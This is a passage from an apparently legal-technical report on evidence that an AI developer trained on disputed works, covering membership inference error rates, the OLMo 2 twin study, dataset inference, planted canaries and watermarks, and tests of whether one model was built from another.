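### Why nobody can measure the true false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this last step cannot work for a commercial model. To them, the false-positive rate that matters concerns one text and many models:

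false-positive rate = share of models trained without the disputed text that the test would still flag

Measuring the false-positive rate of a membership inference test for a particular text would mean training the model many times without that text. Outsiders lack the data, the recipe and the money to do this. They have one finished model, and testing it on other texts doesn't measure the rate for this one. Suppose a model not trained on a certain article would still predict it well in half of all training runs, but would never predict any of the held-out articles well. The held-out set would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

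The example is artificial, but tests do flag some texts by mistake more often than others. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests on image classifiers with a low overall false-positive rate often flagged unused images that closely resembled used ones. The false-positive rate for these lookalikes was up to several thousand times higher. An accused developer could collect lookalikes that it can prove it never used and show the judge that the test flags them too.

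Rezaei and Liu point to a similar mistake in firearms forensics. Examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% in studies where the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the candidates, but 1.5% in a similar study where it might not be.

Zhang and colleagues show that an examiner normally cannot guarantee an error rate. If the developer has published its data and training recipe, the examiner can still estimate one by training a comparable model without the disputed text. For closed models, they recommend relying on verbatim extraction, or on random marks planted before publication, for which the false-positive rate can be calculated.

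### Tests that detected publication dates

Membership inference once looked much more successful than it was, because several benchmarks took their training texts and unused texts from different periods. WikiMIA used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as examples of training data and text from after 2023 as examples of unused data. Other benchmarks did the same with patents and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Newer texts mention newer people and events, which a model predicts less well whether or not it was trained on the older texts. Das and colleagues later showed that simple programs with no access to the model could beat the best published tests on several of these benchmarks.

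A publisher could make the same mistake by comparing its 2022 articles with its 2026 articles. The older ones would probably score higher even if the developer had used neither. Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date removes most of this difference, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have stopped collecting from some sources long before that date. A test on texts from just before the cutoff would then find nothing, even if the developer had used thousands of older ones.

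In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from the published training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. They matched used and unused texts by source and vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality. They checked that a program that only counted words could not tell the two groups apart (its average AUC was 0.50, the level of chance). The two best of the 18 membership tests they tried, one of them the simple zlib ratio, each averaged an AUC of only 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the best tests' 0.18 margin over chance.

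Larger models were somewhat easier to test, but the improvement slowed as size increased. The zlib ratio's average AUC rose from 0.63 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.70 at 13 billion, and then only to 0.72 at 32 billion. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than any other kind of text.

Membership tests can mislead even when the texts being compared differ by only one word. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) took sentences from six classic novels and, for many of them, made a version that was not in the training data by replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". The model assigned the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs. But this effect was about as strong for sentences that appeared once in the training data as for those that appeared 100 times, so it probably reflected the novelist's better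 choice of word rather than memorization. In a small test on famous lines, replacing the edited sentences with newly written ones raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, even though the model and the famous lines stayed the same.

### The OLMo 2 twin study

Banaei and colleagues avoided these problems by using a coin flip to decide which texts a model was trained on. They started from a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute had trained on 4 trillion tokens. They then repeated its mid-training on a further 50 billion tokens, using the institute's data in the same order and with the same settings.

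Before the training run, the researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of texts. The texts in a pair came from the same source and were about equally long and equally hard for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The chosen texts replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of data in the run. The institute's original run therefore served as a comparison, since it used the same data in the same order except for the replaced chunks.

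The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers from the arXiv server, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The researchers had removed candidates that shared a passage of 40 or more words with the model's earlier training data. The new training run then used one text from each pair once.

On average, that single exposure made the tokens of the used texts about 2% more probable than those of their partners, and the used text gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between pairs that it rarely identified an individual text. With the twin as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and, at a 1% false-positive rate, identified only 3.8% of the used texts (186 of 4,832).

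No real examiner would have an exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker reference models. The last column shows how many matched pairs a test of a whole collection needs to detect a used collection 80% of the time while wrongly flagging an unused one 5% of the time (80% power at the 5% level).

| Reference model | AUC | Used texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
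| None (loss score only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

A model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good as the twin, but an examiner could train one only if the developer had published its data and training recipe. For a typical commercial model, the best available reference might be an older version, which was little better than chance for a single text. Without a reference model, Min-K% reached an AUC of only 0.527, and no score had an AUC above 0.566.

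When the researchers set a separate cut-off for each source, the test with the exact twin caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Dividing each text's reference ratio by an estimate of its own random noise raised the overall share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%. For arXiv papers, testing the first 4,096 tokens instead of the first 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, but testing the rest of the paper added almost nothing, so a novelist can't expect a much better result just because a book is long.

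Most of the inserted material was arXiv papers, and the model also got better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. Their tokens became about 4% more probable, which was more than the extra gain from training on a text itself. An examiner who compared a scientist's papers with unrelated texts could therefore mistake training on similar papers for training on the scientist's own.

### What one flag is worth

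With the twin as the reference, the test flagged 3.8% of used texts and 1% of unused ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that the developer used a particular text, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.8 gives 3.8 to 9, or a probability of about 30%. The flag roughly triples the probability that the developer used the text, but the developer still probably did not use it.

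| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 79% | 49% |

If other evidence already puts the probability at 50%, a flag would raise it enough to meet the civil standard of proof, but the other evidence would have contributed most of the support. The absence of a flag barely changes the probability, because the test misses over 96% of used texts.

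Short posts are a partial exception. The 52% detection rate for Stack Exchange gives a likelihood ratio of 52, which would raise a 10% probability to about 85%. Both the ratio and the resulting probability are less certain than they look, because the cut-off depends on the ten highest-scoring posts out of 1,000 not used in training.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual used texts while keeping wrong identifications to about one in 20. They could not identify any with the ordinary reference ratio, even when half the texts in the pool had been used. In the same case, with the ratio adjusted for noise, they correctly identified an average of 54 of the 4,832 used texts and wrongly flagged 3 unused ones. When only 5% of the pool had been used, they identified essentially none with the adjusted ratio.

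### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repeated texts were much easier to detect. The average effect on arXiv papers grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers used once, 14% of those used twice, 41% of those used four times and 79% of those used eight times. Each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so the percentages are rough.

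Nik Khah's results for sentences look quite different. With the simple loss score, the AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the training data, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83. To separate memory from style, Nik Khah also compared how well OLMo 2 and Pythia predicted the same sentences, which appeared a different number of times in each model's training data. Within each novel, a model predicted a sentence slightly better if its training data contained more copies, but the correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

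The two studies are compatible. Banaei and colleagues tested whole papers that were added late in training, and they had an almost identical model for comparison. Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words, whose copies could be anywhere in the training data, and had no such model. Repetition therefore helps most when the examiner has enough text and a close reference model. The most heavily copied works are also often famous, so a model may predict them well partly because other texts discuss and imitate them.

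Banaei and colleagues scored the texts at checkpoints throughout the run and found that a text's effect on the model peaked soon after its use and then faded. Texts used in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, whereas those used in the last sixth kept about 82%. The final model showed almost no difference between the two groups, because the earlier texts had a larger effect to begin with, when the program was adjusting the weights more at each step. An examiner who has a checkpoint from soon after the alleged use should therefore test it as well, because the evidence in it may be several times stronger. This test needs a reference model from the same stage of training.

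After the researchers put both models through the institute's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The texts with the largest effects were often different from those before post-training, so a test on a finished chatbot may flag different works from a test on the model it was built from.

All these figures come from one small model and the last 50 billion tokens before post-training. Larger models generally memorize more, which might make detection easier. But the effect of a text used once near the start of training on 4 trillion tokens would have had much longer to fade.

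### Dataset inference

Dataset inference makes a weak signal useful by combining it across many texts. In the OLMo 2 study, comparing the average scores of equally large groups of used and unused texts, again with the exact twin, gave an AUC of 0.767 for one text per group, 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for 20. A newspaper or photo agency with thousands of works can therefore establish much more reliably whether its works were used than someone with a single article can.

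The method starts with the disputed collection and a held-out set of the same kind. The examiner calculates several membership scores for each text, such as the loss score, Min-K% and the zlib ratio, and combines them into one weighted score. The examiner then runs a statistical test to see whether the disputed texts score higher on average than the held-out ones. If the difference is too large to be chance, the examiner concludes that the developer used the collection.

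Any systematic difference between the two sets can produce the same result, and adding more texts increases statistical confidence in that result without correcting for the difference. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on. The test gave a false positive in more than 99.9% of trials.

That mismatch is easy to spot, but much smaller ones can also cause false accusations. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and split them at random. They fine-tuned a small model on some of the posts, then compared two groups of posts left out of training. The test should have found no difference, but it indicated training in all five versions they tried, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A likely reason is that each version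 took between 5 and 25 passages from every post. Passages from one post share a topic and vocabulary, so they provide less evidence than the same number of passages from different posts, but the test treats them as independent.

A dishonest claimant could exploit this by choosing a held-out set that differs from the disputed one. The court should therefore let the developer inspect the held-out set, or have a neutral expert choose it.

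Most authors have no suitable held-out set. Some suggest using unpublished drafts, but a final version usually reads better than a draft. Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing a book changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from that writing. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia, but not on the books, would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the reviews mention Harry Potter.

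Zhao and colleagues propose making a synthetic held-out set:

1. Cut the author's texts into short passages and train a separate language model on some of them.
2. Give that model the beginnings of the other passages and let it write new endings. The real endings become the disputed set and the new ones the held-out set.
3. Train one program to tell real endings from synthetic ones using only the text, and another using the text plus the tested model's membership scores.
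4. Check whether the second program does better. If so, the tested model probably knows something about the real endings that their style alone doesn't reveal.

This method classified the blogger's posts correctly, with p-values of 0.01 for the used posts and 0.13 for the unused ones. It also gave correct answers at the 5% level for used and unused texts from 16 parts of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. However, four of the 16 unused sets were close to that threshold, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper's text reports all of them as above 0.1. Sixteen sets are also too few to establish a low error rate, because even with no false accusations among them, the true rate could be as high as 17%. The Harry Potter objection also still applies, because a model may know a book's real sentences from quotations on other websites.

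A claimant may also want to know how much of a collection the developer used. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates this share for image generators. The method uses another image model to make an altered copy of each picture, treats the copies as unused pictures, and calculates what mix of used and unused pictures would explain the whole collection's membership scores. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The calculation took 42.5 minutes on a single GPU, whereas training one comparable reference model would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

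The researchers tested only collections that the developer had used at least in part, so the estimate can't replace a test of whether the developer used a collection at all. They connect their method with the US fair use test, which depends partly on how much of a copyrighted work someone used. But the share of a photographer's pictures used in training is not the same as the share used of any one picture.

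### Rewritten data

All these tests look for traces of particular wording, so they become weaker if a developer rewrites the data before training. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts and ran nine membership tests with the originals. The tests performed much worse than on models trained on the originals, although some signal remained in certain cases. The researchers conclude that membership inference is not robust enough to be the only evidence against a developer that may be hiding something.

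This scenario assumes that the judge cannot see the training data, although US courts have often ordered its disclosure. To rewrite texts, the developer also has to obtain the originals, run a program on them and store the results, so download logs, code and computing bills may contain evidence missing from the model's scores.

Developers also rewrite web text to improve its quality, so rewritten data does not prove concealment. Even an ordinary change of file format can weaken the effect. Banaei and colleagues trained their model on papers in LaTeX, a format many scientists write in, and tested it with text taken from the PDF versions. The effect was only about 35% as large as with the LaTeX text, with a wide margin of error. An examiner should therefore try to find out which version of a work the developer had, and test that one.

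Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, tried to detect texts that had been rewritten before training. When they fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on original Wikipedia articles, the loss score separated used from unused articles perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves much stronger traces than pretraining. When they fine-tuned the model on rewritten articles instead and tested it with the originals, the AUC fell to 0.539. They therefore search for the kind of rewriting that the developer may have used. Another language model rewrites both the disputed texts and the held-out set in various styles, and the examiner looks for the style that best separates the two sets. They report that this consistently restored detection across three families of models.

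The search adds a risk of false accusation, because an examiner who tries many styles and keeps the one with the largest difference may find a difference by chance, even if the developer never used the texts. To guard against this, the examiner should choose the style using one part of the collection and run the final test on another. The method still needs a good held-out set.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, has a similar effect. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, studied fast image generators trained only on pictures made by a slower model. Tests for individual images worked on the slower model but were close to guessing on the fast ones. However, a comparison of whole collections showed that the fast models' pictures were closer to the slower model's training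 images than to similar images the slower model had not been trained on. This is evidence about a collection, not any one image, and an unused collection in the same style as the training images might look just as close.

### Material that auditors may not hold

A membership test requires a copy of the disputed item, which is a serious obstacle when possessing it is a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses image generators that may have been trained on child sexual abuse material or on intimate images shared without consent. If police seize such a generator, proof that its training data included known abuse images could help show what its maker intended it for.

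The researchers note that criminal enforcement would require high confidence at a very low false-positive rate, which existing tests do not consistently provide. The tests are more likely to work on small add-on models fine-tuned on a few images, because these models retain stronger traces of each image, but investigators still have to know which image to test for. A test for whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person might be more useful, but it would also have to show that the pictures were sexual, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

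Researchers who cannot lawfully hold child sexual abuse images develop their tests on legal substitutes, and it is uncertain how well the error rates measured on those substitutes apply to the real images. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such images, but the scheme is not yet in operation. The United States has no comparable exemption.

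A membership test for known abuse images has to run the images themselves through the model, so hashes, which only let a platform recognise a file, are not enough. A police unit that lawfully holds the images could run the test and give the court only the scores. It would also need similar images that the developer had not used, for comparison, and other examiners could not lawfully obtain those images to check the result.

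## Marks placed in data before it is published

Owners who have not yet published a work can prepare for a dispute by putting a hidden mark in it. Mapmakers used to invent streets so that a rival's map showing one could be identified as a copy. A model blends its sources, so a mark rarely appears this plainly in its output, and the owner usually needs a statistical test to detect it. If the owner chose the mark at random, anyone can calculate the test's false-positive rate. That rate can't be calculated in the same way for membership inference on ordinary text, because nobody can check how a commercial model would have scored the text without training on it.

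### The canary test

The simplest mark is a canary, a meaningless string that appears nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to every article. They suggest hiding such strings in a part of the page that only web crawlers are likely to read.

Suppose an owner draws 1,000 random strings, publishes one of them in an article and keeps the other 999 secret. An examiner later measures the probability that a model assigns to each string. If the developer did not train the model on the article, the model contains no trace of the owner's choice, so the published string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000, and if it does come first, that is the p-value. The examiner can also accept lower places:

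false-positive rate ≤ number of top places that count as a match ÷ number of strings

Counting any of the top 10 places as a match gives a rate of at most 1%.

A model assigns some strings higher probabilities than others even if it was trained on none of them, for example because their digits repeat. This can't distort the result, because the owner had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing the string the model would have ranked first anyway. The examiner needs no reference model, and the unused strings are an ideal held-out set.

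The calculation is valid only if the owner picks the string at random and the choice doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A randomly chosen name for a novel's hero would fail the second condition, because reviewers would repeat it. A meaningless string that no reader notices should meet it. As with verbatim extraction, a match does not show where the developer got its copy.

Canaries can also help establish when data was copied. A publisher that opted out of text mining on 1 January 2025 could start using new strings that day. A match with one of them would be strong evidence that the developer used a copy made after the opt-out.

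A single canary may leave almost no trace in a model, so a test can miss it even if the test's false-positive rate is known. Pooling many canaries makes the test more sensitive. For example, a publisher could put a different string in each of 100 articles. If the developer used none of the articles, each published string has an even chance of ranking in the top half of its own list. If 65 of the 100 do so, the p-value is about 0.002.

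### Copyright traps

Owners can strengthen the trace by repeating the string. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), working with the team that trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens. They put a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books, varying its length and how often it appeared. Using Llama 2 as the reference model, they then compared the traps with sequences generated in the same way but left out of training. The table gives the AUC for each combination of length and repetition.

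| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Most of these results are close to chance. Even the best is too weak to prove much about a single book, though it is far better than the AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 that two existing tests achieved on books without traps. Traps made of less predictable text were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to 0.8 for the least predictable.

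Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, which would slightly more than double the length of an average book in the study, and novelists are unlikely to accept that. Meeus and colleagues think the method is more practical for websites, which can hide the text from readers. They put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a widely used crawler collected it.

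A large website can also use weaker traps by pooling the results from many of them. Suppose an examiner compares each trap with one unused sequence, and the trap scores higher 55% of the time, as an AUC of 0.55 implies. The site would need about 600 traps for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. With an AUC of 0.748, it would need about 23.

Repetition also makes traps vulnerable to the programs that developers use to remove duplicate text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ by a few words. In the paper's experiments, CroissantLLM still memorized these traps when fine-tuned on documents that contained them.

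### Watermarked rewordings

An owner can spread a mark through a whole text by rewording it. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) proposes a method, STAMP, in which a language model rewords each text several times. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a suspect model predicts the published versions better than the private ones, its developer probably trained on the published ones. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to machine-written text whether or not they were trained on it, which biases comparisons between an author's original and a machine's rewording. STAMP avoids this bias because the same language model writes all the versions it compares.

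The rewording program also adds a watermark. Before it chooses each word, it uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green words. Each version has its own key, so the versions differ in many small word choices.

To test STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included reworded questions from four test sets. Each set made up less than 0.001% of the text and appeared once. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership tests on individual questions did no better than chance. STAMP still detected questions that were reworded without a watermark, but the p-values were much higher. The signal also weakened as the researchers added more unmarked text, although it changed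 little between 4 and 6 billion tokens. A commercial pretraining run can be thousands of times longer, so its signal could be much weaker.

STAMP's false-positive rate is less certain than that of a canary test. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) tested STAMP with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had not been trained on the marked data. At a nominal 5% level, up to 15.8% of the tests gave a false positive. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is convincing. STAMP treats each text as independent evidence, yet the same few keys determine the wording of the whole dataset. If a model happens to assign higher probabilities to the wording produced by the published key, that bias affects every comparison.

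Ranking whole versions, as in the canary test, would restore a known error rate, but with only four private versions, the published one would have a 1 in 5 chance of coming first even if the model had not been trained on it. It is better to choose the published version at random, separately for each text, so that a bias towards one key tends to cancel out.

Rewording suits some works better than others. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge reworded versions of their own abstracts. Of the 40 versions, the researchers accepted or preferred 28, wanted minor edits to 11 and wanted major edits to one. Poets would probably accept fewer rewordings of their poems. Like most membership tests, STAMP requires token probabilities.

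### Marks that carry over into a model's output

An examiner can detect some marks from a model's answers alone. If a developer trains on text with a green-list watermark, the new model tends to choose green words slightly more often. Researchers call this effect radioactivity. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and an examiner with the key scores 10,000 words of a model's output. A model without the watermark should produce about 5,000 green words. If the model produces 5,150, the p-value is about 0.001, provided the examiner has not counted repeated phrases as separate evidence.

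In their critique of membership inference, Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have detected radioactivity, the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it, when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The watermarked text can be another model's answers, so radioactivity also matters in disputes over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

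*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a more sensitive version for fine-tuning data. The owner rewords the entire dataset using SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The examiner then asks the suspect model questions from the dataset and scores only the words where several choices were plausible, because the watermark affects those most. In 12 tests on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, all the p-values were 0.05 or lower, and ten were below 1 in 100 million. The developer in these tests had fine-tuned the models only on marked data.

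Huang and colleagues tried a harder case, with only 1,000 short multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on three such datasets, using five random keys for each pairing of model and dataset. At the 5% level, TRACE detected the mark in 36 of the 60 runs, and the green-word test detected it in 10.

Huang and colleagues' own method, which detected it in 58, marks pairs of words. The owner picks 250 pairs at random and lightly edits the texts so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. For example, one question about what keeps the Moon "orbiting around Earth" gained the words "found" and "scientists". The examiner asks the suspect model to write 20,000 new questions and checks whether the chosen pairs occur together more often than other pairs. As with canaries, the random choice lets the examiner calculate the false-positive rate,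 whatever the model or its training data. In tests on two models that had not been trained on marked data, the actual rate generally stayed at or below the calculated one.

### How much marked data a test needs

The most favourable results often come from training runs in which marked data makes up an unusually large share of the training data. The table below compares these shares. In the word-pair tests, a detection means a median p-value below 0.05.

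| Mark | Parameters and type of training | Marked share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright traps | 1.3 billion, full pretraining | Under 0.04% for all 7,500 books | AUC of 0.75 at best |
| STAMP | 1 billion, continued pretraining | Under 0.001% per set | 4 of 4 sets |
| Word pairs | 2–9 billion, fine-tuning | 3.3% | 4 of 4 models |
| Word pairs | 2–9 billion, fine-tuning | 0.7% | 2 of 4 models |
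| TRACE, retested | 2–9 billion, fine-tuning | 100% | 36 of 60 runs |
| Green words in output, retested | 2–9 billion, fine-tuning | 100% | 10 of 60 runs |

Image marks can also fail when only a small share of the images is marked. *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 ways of marking image datasets, including ten for classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In the main test, seven of those ten stopped working when the marked share fell from 1% to 0.1%.

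*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) plants rare words, unusual phrases or invented facts in documents, then checks whether a model assigns higher probabilities to text related to these marks than to similar control text. Weinberg reports that it detects 73.4% of models trained on the documents, at a 1% false-positive rate, when 10% of the documents carry a mark. Dividing 73.4% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, a figure that seems usable in court.

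That ratio does not match the rest of the paper. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detection rates for 10% marking are 77.8%, 74.0% and 68.3% for large, medium and small models. They average 73.4%, which would make the ratio about 15. The average test score for large models gives a second estimate. It is 2.35, almost exactly the cut-off of 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate, so about half the models should pass, giving a ratio of about 50. The choice of ratio matters if other evidence gives a 10% chance that the developer used the documents.

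| Basis for the calculation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 73.4% detection at 1%, as Weinberg states | 73 | 89% |
| 73.4% detection at 5%, from the detailed results | 15 | 62% |
| About 51% detection at 1%, from the average score | 51 | 85% |

None of these ratios is ready for use in court, because Weinberg did not train any language models. The ratios come from a simulation that assumes how much a mark changes a model's scores, so they depend on that assumption being right. Many publishers would also find some of the marks unacceptable, such as the inserted claim that "quantum-resistant hashing uses the Weinberg transform".

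The 10% is a share of the owner's documents, not of the developer's whole corpus. Few owners could supply 10% of a large pretraining corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens, or 12.5 million novels. A newspaper with 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each would supply less than 0.07% of that corpus, and if it had marked one article in ten, the marked text would make up less than 0.007% of it. Shares of 5% or 10% are more plausible in fine-tuning, where a developer may take much of a small dataset from one source.

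### When many owners test the same model

Marks can interfere with one another if many owners use the same method. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures marked by up to five owners, each with different secret settings, then tested for the mark of another owner whose pictures they had left out. They set the cut-off to give a 5% false-positive rate. With one owner's marked pictures in the training data, the worst-affected method detected the absent owner's mark in 6.93% of tests on individual images. With five owners, it did so in 84.67%, almost as often as it detected the marks of owners whose pictures were used (87.52%). The likelihood ratio fell from about 12 to 1.03, so a match gave almost no evidence that an owner's pictures had been used.

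Ren and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned what the marks had in common. When each owner used a different method, this method's false-alarm rate fell to 9.73%, but another's rose to 34.53%. Comparing a mark with unused marks of the same kind would expose the problem, because the uninvolved owner's mark would not stand out if the model responded to all of them.

Even without interference, false alarms become likely when enough people test. Suppose 100 owners each test a model whose developer used none of their work, at a 1% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that to about 1%, each owner would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which in a canary test means drawing at least 10,000 strings.

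If 100 owners each run a test with a 1% false-positive rate on a model that was not trained on their works, on average one will get a match by chance. A court may see only that owner, because the other 99 have no reason to sue. The court should ask how many owners tested the model, and how many models and marks the claimant tried. An owner with marks in several works can also hold some back and test them only after a first match. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both give false matches is 1 in 10,000.

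### Marks that disappear

Developers can remove crude marks accidentally, because programs that clean training data may delete repeated passages, strings that look like gibberish, or text hidden from readers. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, and they found that common quality filters left their traps in place. But a developer that wanted to hide its sources could filter more aggressively.

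Subtler marks are harder to filter out, but they weaken when someone edits the text. Huang and colleagues randomly deleted words from one marked dataset before fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The p-value for a green-word test that used the model's next-word predictions rose from about 5 in a billion to 0.059, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The p-value for the word-pair test rose from about 5 in a million to 0.007. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no mark is guaranteed to survive unlimited rewriting.

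Altering a model's outputs can also hide marks. When Ren and colleagues added strong noise to classifiers' output scores, the detection rate for one mark fell from 91% to 68%, though the noise also made the classifiers less accurate. Failure to detect a mark is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use the work.

### What the owner must do beforehand

A developer facing a match will ask whether the claimant invented the evidence afterwards. For example, if the published string ranks 300th out of 1,000, a dishonest claimant could replace the 299 strings above it with lower-scoring ones and then report that the published string ranks first.

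To rule this out, the owner should lodge a dated pre-commitment with a neutral party before publication, covering the full list of strings, the choice of string, any watermark key, and the planned test and cut-off. SIGIL similarly has the owner seal the marks and settings in escrow. The owner must then keep the original files unchanged. Dated copies of the web page can show that the mark was there.

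A deposit alone does not stop an owner from depositing dozens of lists with different people and showing the court only the one that worked. This would be harder if the neutral party drew the strings and chose which one to publish, or if there were a public register of deposits.

The alternative strings that the owner did not publish also have to stay secret until the test. An owner who enters them into a commercial chatbot gives them to its developer, which may train a later model on the conversation. Entering only the published string would be worse, because the later model might rank it above the alternatives even if the developer never trained on the article. It is safer for a neutral expert to run the test on a saved copy of the model, under an order that bars the developer from keeping the strings.

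## Showing that one model was built from another

A developer can benefit from disputed data without ever having a copy of it, by building on a model that someone else trained on that data. It can copy the other model's weights and train them further, or it can train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In either case, the developer could hand over all its files and none would contain the disputed data.

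Suppose a company downloads a model that its developer trained on pirated books, then fine-tunes it on records of customer complaints. The company's files contain only the complaints, but its product can still reproduce passages that the original model memorized and fine-tuning did not erase. Companies often build products by fine-tuning another developer's model. According to Fortune (2026), the coding startup Cursor has said that it built its model Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

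Distillation passes on less, because the new model learns only from what the original one writes. If the original model answers a request for a song with its lyrics, the lyrics enter the new training set as a generated answer, without a title or a songwriter's name. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes chains of models, each trained on the filtered outputs of the one before. It argues that any overlap with the original works eventually looks like coincidence, and proposes a legal presumption against models derived from an infringing one. The argument about coincidence is convincing for style and short phrases but less so for long passages, since 500 consecutive words of a novel are no more likely to be a coincidence in a third-generation model than in the first.

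A claimant who proves that one model was built from another can reuse evidence about the original model's training data. For example, if a product's weights come from Llama 3.1 70B, the evidence that Meta trained that model on Books3 also applies to the product.

### Comparing the weights

An examiner who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if their developers used the same design and data. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. One block of weights in a medium-sized language model may contain about 17 million numbers (4,096 × 4,096). The correlation between two unrelated blocks of this size is typically around 0.0002, whereas the correlation between a block and its fine-tuned copy usually stays close to 1.

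Real weights are not perfectly random, so the examiner should also compare models known to be unrelated. A model's internal units can be stored in a different order without changing its behavior, so a careful examiner matches up the units before comparing weights.

A strong correlation shows a common origin but not who copied whom. Both developers may have started from the same public model, which its licence may allow. Dated checkpoints can help settle which of these happened. Access is a harder problem. A company that offers its model only through a website keeps the weights to itself, so a claimant may need a court order to see them.

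### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does not need the suspect model's weights. It works because a model's memory of a training example fades as training continues. Suppose a developer trained a model on two equally predictable articles, one at the start of the run and one at the end. On average, the model will predict the later article slightly better, and so will a copy of the model. An independently trained model should predict both equally well on average, because the developer shuffled the articles at random.

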